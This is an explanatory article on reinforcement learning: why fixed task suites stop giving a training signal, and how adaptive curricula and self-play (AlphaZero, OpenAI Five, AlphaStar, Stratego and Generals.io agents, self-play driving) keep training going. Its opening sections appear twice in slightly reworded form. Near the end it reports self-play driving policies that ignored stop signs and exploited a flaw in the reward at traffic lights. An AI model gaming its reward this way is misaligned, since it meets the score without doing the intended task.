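# Adaptive curricula and self-play: training whose difficulty rises with the agent, and whether it selects for general planning

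## Why a fixed set of tasks stops teaching

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm changes the agent so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Researchers use it to train programs that play games, controllers for robots and, more recently, language models that solve problems in mathematics and code. The simplest approach uses a fixed task suite, a set or distribution of tasks that stays the same however good the agent becomes. An adaptive curriculum instead picks or generates tasks according to the agent's current ability. In self-play, the agent's opponent is a current or past copy of itself. In both, the difficulty is meant to rise as the agent improves. Researchers disagree about whether this only keeps an agent improving for longer or also pushes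 it towards general planning. The arguments for both views start from a limit of fixed suites that can mostly be explained with arithmetic.

### How an update uses reward

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. After each action the environment supplies a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 on finishing a task and a discount factor of 0.99 per step. An agent that finishes in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84, so finishing sooner gives a higher return. A language model answering a mathematics problem usually receives one reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the return equals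 that reward.

Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly. For each sampled attempt, the algorithm computes which small change to the network's weights would make that attempt more probable. It then multiplies that change by the attempt's advantage, which is how much the attempt beat a baseline. The baseline can be the average reward over the sampled attempts, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, or a separately learned value function's estimate. The update makes attempts more likely if they scored above the baseline and less likely if they scored below it.

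Suppose a model tries one problem eight times and gets six right. The mean reward is 0.75, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75, and the update moves the model towards the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones. If it gets all eight right, the mean is 1, every advantage is 0, and the weights don't change, because differences in reward between attempts are the only learning signal.

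### Eight attempts at a task

Much current training of reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which measures each attempt's advantage relative to the group mean in this way and then divides it by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the resulting update is a contrast between the correct and incorrect attempts, multiplied by that standard deviation. If k of G attempts succeed, the multiplier is √(k(G−k))/G. With eight attempts, it is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.33 when seven do, and zero when all eight do.

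The chance that all eight attempts in a group have the same outcome depends on p, the agent's success rate on the task. If the attempts are independent, all eight succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1−p)⁸, so the task yields a signal with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸. The variance of a success-or-failure reward, also called the learnability score, is p(1−p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

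| Success rate p | Reward variance p(1−p) | Chance that 8 attempts differ | Chance that 64 attempts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.06 |

Between p = 0.98 and p = 0.999 the agent improves by less than two percentage points, while the share of useful groups drops almost nineteenfold, though not to zero. Making more attempts per task would help, but it takes a lot of computation, because a single failure takes 1/(1−p) attempts on average, or fifty at 0.98 and a thousand at 0.999. A method called DAPO instead samples extra tasks and discards the unanimous groups. Every update then contains a comparison, but the trainer has to sample about seven tasks for each one it can use at p = 0.98, and about 125 at 0.999.

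When one of eight attempts fails, the update is still sizeable (0.33 against a maximum of 0.5), so the problem is mainly that such updates become less frequent. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, states that small checker errors, incomplete code tests and skewed answer distributions can dominate the remaining signal near saturation. This seems right. If a model solves a problem 999 times in a thousand and the checker wrongly rejects one correct answer in a thousand, about half of the apparent failures are checker errors.

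Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, so the signal fades task by task. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with 64 attempts, 17% still would give none. They also simulated training on 6,000 problems, each with its own one-parameter policy. As the policies mastered their problems, the share that gave no signal rose towards 100%. Transfer between problems, which the simulation leaves out, could speed up this process in a real network.

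He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that 28–45% of batches in training runs on mathematics gave no usable gradient, even though they had chosen problems of intermediate difficulty. Across 245 configurations, the rate of this collapse early in training accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so this correlation does not show that collapse alone caused the poor results. The collapse rate also combines groups in which every attempt failed with groups in which every attempt succeeded.

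### Reward saturation, lost signal and capability plateau

People use the word "saturated" for several conditions that often occur together. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a group in which every attempt earns the maximum reward. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies it to a run whose groups still vary in reward but whose average is near its ceiling, and calls a run "stalled" when the attempts within each group all earn the same reward. Three conditions are worth distinguishing. In reward saturation, the agent earns close to the maximum on its training tasks. The learning signal has vanished when attempts at the same task no longer differ in reward. A capability plateau means that the agent has stopped improving on held-out measures, whatever happens to its training reward.

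A group of attempts gives no training signal if every attempt fails, just as it gives none if every attempt succeeds, so the signal can vanish even when reward is far below its ceiling. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a task that the model solves once in ten thousand attempts. Even with 128 attempts per group, about 98.7% of groups produce no update. Replacing easy tasks with hard ones is therefore not enough on its own, because the new tasks must also be within the model's reach.

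Capability can also plateau while the reward is still rising. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over the training problems of MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics. For the first five passes, training success and accuracy on held-out problems rose together. After that, training success climbed from 68.7% to 77.1%, but held-out accuracy stayed at around 72%. On two harder benchmarks, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6% over those later passes. The training problems still provided plenty of signal, but it taught the model to solve the same problems more reliably, with an ever narrower range of solutions. The model may have run short of fresh problems rather than hard ones. An adaptive curriculum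 usually supplies both, so an experiment that finds an advantage for such a curriculum has to separate the effect of fresh problems from that of harder ones.

Test accuracy can keep rising after training accuracy saturates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, copied until it filled the batch. Training accuracy saturated before step 100, but average test accuracy rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. With about 1,200 problems, training accuracy was still below its ceiling after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy had not improved significantly since step 1,000.

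The batch size partly explains why the one-problem run kept improving after its reward had saturated. Each step used 128 groups of eight attempts at the same problem, so even at p = 0.999 about one group per step would still contain a failure and provide some training signal. Wang and colleagues also included an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that encourages varied outputs. Without it, the model improved little after step 150. However, the reward does not account for the whole rise in test scores, because in the same experiments the entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy on one benchmark from 36.0% to 63.4%.

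## Why a fixed set of tasks stops teaching

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm changes the agent to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that solve problems in mathematics and code. In the simplest arrangement, the tasks form a fixed task suite, a set or distribution of tasks that stays the same however good the agent becomes. An adaptive curriculum picks or generates tasks according to the agent's current ability. In self-play, the agent's opponent is a current or past copy of itself, so the opposition gets stronger as the agent does. Both methods aim to make training harder as the agent improves. The dispute is over whether this only keeps the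 agent improving for longer or also pushes it towards general planning. The case for either claim starts from a limit of fixed suites that can be explained mostly by arithmetic.

### How an update uses reward

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. After each action the environment supplies a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 for finishing a task and a discount factor of 0.99 per step. An agent that finishes in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84, so the discount favours speed. A language model answering a mathematics problem usually receives only one reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0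 otherwise, and the return is just that reward.

Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly. For each sampled attempt, the algorithm computes the small change to the network's weights that would make that attempt more probable. It then multiplies this change by the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, so attempts that beat the baseline become more likely and those that fall below it become less likely. The baseline can be the average reward over the sampled attempts, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, or an estimate from a separately learned value function.

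Suppose a model tries one problem eight times and gets six right. The mean reward is 0.75, so each correct attempt has an advantage (its reward minus the mean) of +0.25 and each wrong one has −0.75. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the model gets all eight right, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the weights don't change. The learning signal comes only from differences in reward between attempts, however high the rewards are.

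### Eight attempts at a task

Much current training of reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes advantages relative to the group mean in this way, then divides them by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the resulting update is a contrast between the correct and incorrect attempts, multiplied by that standard deviation. If k of G attempts succeed, the multiplier is √(k(G−k))/G. With eight attempts, it is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.33 when seven do, and zero when all eight do.

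The chance that a group of eight attempts is unanimous depends on p, the agent's success rate on the task. If the attempts are independent, all eight succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1−p)⁸, so the task yields a signal with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸. The variance of a success-or-failure reward, also called the learnability score, is p(1−p). It peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

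| Success rate p | Reward variance p(1−p) | Chance that 8 attempts differ | Chance that 64 attempts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.06 |

As p rises from 0.98 to 0.999, the agent improves by less than two percentage points, but the share of useful groups drops almost nineteenfold. Taking more attempts per task can help, but a single failure takes an average of 1/(1−p) attempts to appear, which is fifty at 0.98 and a thousand at 0.999. Another remedy, part of a method called DAPO, is to sample extra tasks and discard the unanimous groups. Every update then includes both successes and failures, but the trainer has to sample about seven tasks for each usable one at p = 0.98, and about 125 at 0.999.

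When one of eight attempts fails, the update is still fairly large (0.33 against a maximum of 0.5), so the main loss is that such updates become less frequent. The rare failures may also not be worth learning from. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that when a model solves nearly every problem, small checker errors, incomplete code tests and skewed answer distributions can dominate the remaining signal. This seems right from the arithmetic. If a model solves a problem 999 times in a thousand and the checker wrongly rejects one correct answer in a thousand, about half of the apparent failures are checker errors.

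Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, so the signal fades task by task. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with 64 attempts, 17% still would not. They also simulated training on 6,000 problems, each with its own one-parameter policy. As the policies mastered their problems, the share of problems giving no signal rose towards 100%. The simulation leaves out transfer between problems, which could speed this up in a real network.

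He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that 28–45% of batches in mathematics training runs gave no usable gradient. Across 245 configurations, the rate of this collapse early in training accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The correlation is strong, but the configurations also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so it does not show that collapse alone caused the poor results. The collapse rate also includes both groups in which every attempt failed and groups in which every attempt succeeded.

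### Reward saturation, lost signal and capability plateau

People use the word "saturated" for several conditions that often occur together. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a group of attempts that all earn the maximum reward. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies it to a run whose average reward is near a ceiling but whose groups still contain different rewards. It calls a run "stalled" when all attempts in each group earn the same reward. Three conditions are worth distinguishing. Reward saturation means that the agent earns close to the maximum on its training tasks. The learning signal has vanished when attempts at the same task no longer differ in reward. A capability plateau means that the agent has stopped improving on held-out measures, regardless of its training reward.

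The training signal can vanish even when reward is far below its maximum, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update, just like a group that all succeed. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a task that the model solves once in ten thousand attempts. Even with 128 attempts per group, about 98.7% of groups produce no update. Replacing easy tasks with hard ones therefore helps only if the model can solve the hard ones often enough to learn from them.

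Capability can also plateau while the reward is still rising. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over the training problems of MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics. For the first five passes, training success and accuracy on held-out problems rose together. Over the remaining passes, training success climbed from 68.7% to 77.1% while held-out accuracy stayed at around 72%. On two harder benchmarks, the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6% over the same period. The reward still provided plenty of signal, but it trained the model to solve the same problems more reliably with an ever narrower range of solutions. The model may have lacked fresh problems rather than hard ones. An adaptive curriculum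 usually supplies both, so researchers who find an advantage for such a curriculum still have to determine which of the two was responsible.

Test accuracy can keep rising after training accuracy has saturated. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, copied until it filled the batch. Training accuracy saturated before step 100, but average test accuracy rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. When they used about 1,200 problems instead, test accuracy did not improve significantly between steps 1,000 and 2,000, even though training accuracy was still below its ceiling.

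The arithmetic partly explains the one-problem run. Each step used 128 groups of eight attempts at the same problem, so even at p = 0.999 about one group per step would still contain a failure. Some training signal therefore probably remained after the reward had saturated. Wang and colleagues also included an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that encourages varied outputs, and without it the model improved little after step 150. The reward also doesn't account for the whole rise in test scores, since the entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy on one benchmark by 27 points.

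Yang and colleagues tested more directly how much a model can still learn from tasks it already solves. They trained two small Qwen models, using only MATH problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for the smaller model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the larger. Some of that gain may come from problems the models had not mastered, since a problem that a model solves 90% of the time passes this filter 43% of the time. When Yang and colleagues then had each model write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them into every group of eight, the averages rose to 31.5 and 41.2.

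A control experiment left the attempts unchanged and added imaginary zero rewards when computing the group's mean and spread. This gives the correct attempts positive advantages again but adds no information. The larger model ended at 32.9 or 35.9, depending on the number of zeros, which is no real improvement on where it began. So it seems that restoring the size of the update is not enough, and that having an informative failure to compare against matters. A trainer can get more out of a fixed suite than its reward curve suggests, but the gains are a few points on small models, and the problems get no harder.

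### Problems that agents make for one another

A fixed suite of tasks may also teach heuristics instead of planning. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps a situation to an action without comparing possible futures, such as a driver's rule of always turning left at the church. Planning means choosing an action by representing and comparing the consequences of several, as a driver does when comparing two routes before setting off. If a heuristic and a planner earn the same reward on every training task, the reward doesn't favor either, and which one emerges depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

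*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a game to argue against fixed tasks. A lone player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The rules barely change, but the game stays difficult because the opponent also learns.

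Leibo and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, thought that much of their field was in the lone player's position. Researchers could raise the ceiling on an agent's ability only by building more and more varied environments, which is slow work, like designing video games. They called this bottleneck the "problem problem". They proposed that evolution avoids it because each species' innovations change the environment to which other species must adapt, as when early photosynthesisers filled the atmosphere with oxygen. They used the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of challenges that arises because learning agents keep changing the problem for one another.

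The Go thought experiment shows that an agent can run out of things to learn from a task without an opponent, but it doesn't show that having an opponent always prevents this. Leibo and colleagues note that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same few strategies forever. They were more encouraged by large games such as chess and Go, where self-play programs like AlphaZero kept finding new strategies.

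Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already made a bolder claim in an email to colleagues on 12 June 2017, reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), Sutskever argued that agents placed together always face the right level of challenge, whether they are children or superintelligences, because each has to outsmart others of about its own ability. He concluded that the "solution" to self-play was to become more and more intelligent, "without bound".

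Sutskever has since retreated from part of this. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said self-play had appealed to him as a way to make models from computation, without data, but he called its past competitive forms "too narrow", good for negotiation, conflict, strategising and certain social skills. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but narrowness is the weak point in the 2017 argument. An opponent of equal strength ensures that the agent has something left to learn, but not that it will learn general intelligence.

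The claim to be tested has two parts, which need separate evidence. The first is that the pressure to improve does not run out when difficulty rises with the agent. The second is that this pressure favours general planning over a growing stock of heuristics. An arms race could sustain the pressure indefinitely while producing only more refined reflexes. Planning could also emerge from a fixed suite of tasks, if the suite were varied enough for search to outperform memorised rules, but the suite could then stop creating pressure to improve.

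## How self-play keeps the opponent at the learner's level

Programs have trained against themselves since the 1950s, mostly in board games, where a computer can simulate the rules exactly and a win is easy to score. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, described a checkers program that improved partly by playing another version of itself. It scored each position with a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage, and adjusted the weights to bring this score closer to the one it calculated by looking a few moves ahead. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, developed TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that scored positions with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. As TD-Gammon played itself, it shifted its estimate of the winning chances at each move towards the estimate one move later, and at the end towards the actual result. It played almost as well as the best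 humans.

These programs still needed a good deal of human help. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues note that earlier self-play programs used features people had designed, and that some also relied on hand-picked piece values or on existing programs as training opponents. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started from random play and received only the rules and the board. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version that had learned partly from human expert games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

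### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero has a single neural network with weights θ. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move, written **p**, and an estimate of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The bold distinguishes the move probabilities **p** from the success rate p.

The program doesn't play the network's favourite move straight away. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move so far. U is a bonus for exploration, equal to

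k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and k is a constant. The search therefore begins with moves that the network rates highly, then shifts towards moves that have led to good positions. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search averages the result into the Q of every move along the path.

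At the end, the search turns its visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, **π**. If 960 of the 1,600 simulations went through one move, that move gets a probability of 0.6. AlphaGo Zero sampled its moves from **π** for the first 30 moves of a training game, to keep the games varied, and after that played the most visited move. The same network and the same search choose the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the program labels every position with its search probabilities **π** and with the final result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if that player lost and 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

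(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the error is 0.8² = 0.64. A single result is noisy, since players sometimes win from bad positions. But over many similar positions, the squared error is smallest when v equals the average result, so training moves v towards 0.2 for positions that the player wins 60% of the time and loses 40%.

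The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's, computed by summing −π log p over all the moves. If only two moves matter, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the search gave them 0.4 and 0.6, the term is 1.42. It falls to its minimum of 0.67 when the network's probabilities match the search's. Training thus teaches the network to propose immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find.

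The last term, c‖θ‖², penalises the sum of the squared weights, which helps to prevent overfitting. AlphaGo Zero set c to 0.0001.

The updated network guides the next round of searches, which supply the next round of targets. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with its latest weights.

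AlphaZero's rating passed that of Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, the fully trained program won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. It won 90, lost 8 and drew 2 against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so its network must have been directing the search towards promising moves.

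Silver and colleagues used nearly the same settings in all three games, but they trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The training method is general, at least across board games of this kind, but it produces networks that each specialize in one game.

### An opponent that improves with the learner

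In a zero-sum game, an agent playing a copy of itself wins as often as it loses, however good it is. Its average reward stays at zero throughout training, and its success rate stays at one half, where the learnability score is highest. On a fixed suite, the success rate climbs as the agent improves.

The reward curve is flat, so it can't show whether the agent is improving. Researchers measure progress with Elo ratings instead. On this scale, a player who is D points ahead should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the games. Suppose that each generation of an agent beats the one before it 60% of the time. Those odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. After ten generations, the newest agent leads the first by about 704 points. This corresponds to odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the newest agent would beat the first about 98% of the time.

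This calculation assumes that skill is transitive. If strategies cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the tenth generation may be no better than the first. But AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested.

An equal opponent also doesn't guarantee a useful training signal. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which each player tries to find and capture the other's hidden base. Two untrained copies are equally matched, but they move at random and rarely capture anything, so they learn nothing from most games. Because self-play didn't set a useful difficulty at the start, the researchers added a curriculum of their own. They first placed the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart, then widened the distance in stages to 17 to 28 steps.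 The agent moved up a stage once it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that made random moves.

Later in training, experience was also wasted on the many positions from games that one side had effectively won. The choice of move there hardly affected the result, so the advantages were close to zero. When Straka and colleagues trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, the agent completed twice as many rounds of training in 24 hours. Matching players evenly keeps the overall result of a game uncertain, but much of the game may still provide little training signal.

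### Search as a teacher

Tree search gives the network a different training signal, one that doesn't require an opponent. Silver and colleagues call the search in AlphaGo Zero a "policy improvement operator" because it takes the network's move probabilities and usually returns better ones. The network learns from the difference between the two. This gives it far more information than the result does, since the search supplies a probability for every legal move in every position, while a game has only one result.

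Silver and colleagues measured how much search added to the final version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the network's most probable move. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, a rate too low to check by playing the games. The network alone was still strong, rating only slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the search-based program that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

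Silver and colleagues describe an earlier team that trained a network, without an opponent, to copy the choices of a tree search in Atari video games. That search was fixed and didn't use the trained network, so its choices never improved. AlphaZero's search uses the network it is training, so as the network improves, the search finds better moves for it to copy.

The two pressures also depend on each other. If AlphaZero trained against a very weak opponent, it would win nearly every game, and v would drift towards 1 in almost every position. All moves would then look equally good, so the exploration bonus would spread the visits roughly according to the network's own probabilities, **p**. The search would return something close to **p**, and the network would learn little from copying it. A strong opponent keeps the values different enough for the search to distinguish better moves from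 worse ones.

To compare AlphaGo Zero's training against an improving opponent with training on fixed data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human expert games. The second network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-trained player was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that the combination of self-play, search and a constant supply of fresh games works better than imitating a fixed set of games. Because the self-trained network had all three, the experiment can't separate the opponent's contribution from that of the search.

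### The part that engineers wrote

AlphaZero plans with a tree search that engineers wrote before training began and that training did not change. The engineers also supplied its world model, which predicts how actions change the environment. This model consists of the exact rules of the game, which AlphaZero uses to work out the position after each move it considers. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own world model, but engineers still wrote its search by hand.

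Training shaped the judgements that the search relies on, which are what moves are worth considering and who is winning. AlphaZero's strength alone therefore doesn't show that self-play produces planners. Engineers can also get a planner by attaching the same search to a network trained in some other way, as Silver and colleagues did with the network trained on human games.

The network without search is more informative, because no one wrote a planning procedure into it. It may rely on very good pattern recognition, or it may have learned to look ahead somewhat, as researchers have since found in some chess networks. In Go, its Elo rating is far lower when it chooses moves in a single pass than when it uses search.

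### Self-play without tree search

Some teams have trained agents by self-play with no tree search during training, so the network has no planner to imitate. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes one such agent, OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 with a policy gradient method. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map that they can only partly see, and one game takes about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned.

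OpenAI Five had a good deal of help. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written scripts decided the order in which it bought items. It also received rewards for intermediate events such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues considered these rewards important to successful training. Each game involved so many decisions that rewarding only wins would have made it hard to tell which decisions had mattered.

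DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned by imitating human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitation alone put it above 84% of human players. It then trained for 44 days with a policy gradient method against a league of current and past agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Vinyals and colleagues chose a league because agents in plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies. The final agents reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with all three of the game's races and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

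Human games still influenced this second stage, because training penalized the agents for straying from the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent trained to fight with ground units will lose more often when it first tries aircraft, and that random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build and use aircraft well. Playing a stronger opponent shows that an agent's strategy is inadequate, but doesn't necessarily help the agent find a better one.

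Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. DeepMind's program for it, DeepNash (2022), learned by self-play and used no search. It won 42 of 50 counted games on a website for human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that its opponents there were far from the top level. When DeepNash played at the 2023 world championship as a demonstration, it won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

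The rival program, Ataraxos, trained its playing networks for a week on 16 graphics processors. The total cost, including a separate network that guesses the hidden pieces, was under $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. In 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Before each move in that match, Ataraxos searched by sampling likely identities for the hidden pieces and playing out the candidate moves, but it did not use search to generate its training games. According to Sokota and colleagues, search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. The gain is small compared with the one in Go, although they warn that Elo can understate differences in Stratego, where good players randomise a lot.

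Sokota and colleagues also tested a network without search in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side. It played 50 games against each of three leading players and won all three series, 36–12, 29–17 and 26–21, with the remaining games drawn. The closest series was against Niemeijer, by then the top-ranked Barrage player. With search, the program beat him 31–14 in a second series.

The agent that Straka and colleagues built for Generals.io has an even simpler design. Once the bases are at their normal distance, it trains only against its current self, and its reward depends only on whether it wins or loses. Its network chooses each move directly. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won all 13 of its rated games against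 Human.exe, a hand-written bot that works through about thirty possible plans each turn.

| Program | Game | Opponents in training | Search in training | Search in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Latest version | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Latest and older versions | No | No |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | League of agents | No | No |
| DeepNash | Stratego | Itself | No | No |
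| Ataraxos | Stratego | Itself | No | Yes |
| Straka and colleagues' agent | Generals.io | Latest version | No | No |

Self-play can take a network to superhuman strength without a planner to copy, at least in Barrage and Generals.io. These results support the view that an opponent that improves with the learner can sustain progress for a long time. They are much weaker evidence of planning, because a network with good enough heuristics can beat a planner without planning itself. Straka and colleagues found one component of their network whose attention fell on the right part of the map for the hidden enemy base in 32% of turns after first contact, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The network seems to have learned something about where the base is likely to be. A planner and a good heuristic would both need that information, and the experiment doesn't establish whether the network used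 it to choose moves.

### Traffic and football

Self-play has also become a common way to train drivers in simulation. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), one policy controls up to 64 road users at once, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. The driving simulator paper *TerraZero* (2026) calls Gigaflow (2025) the most comprehensive demonstration of this approach so far. Gigaflow's policies coped well with changed conditions, but all its maps were synthetic and all its vehicles had the same dynamics. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes other work in which self-play across thousands of scenarios from the self-driving company Waymo produced agents that reached their goals more than 99% of the time, with few collisions.

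The argument for self-play is weaker in traffic than in Go, because one driver's success needn't be another's failure. All the copies can improve together and approach the maximum reward, much as they would on a fixed suite. If success at reaching the goal were the only reward, the learnability score at a 99% success rate would be only about 0.01. Better copies may even make the task easier, because they learn to get out of each other's way.

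*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a project that aims to put a self-play policy on the roads of Tartu, Estonia, provides some evidence of this. Its policies crossed intersections without collisions in constructed tests, but they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights, and performed worse than Gigaflow on standard benchmarks.

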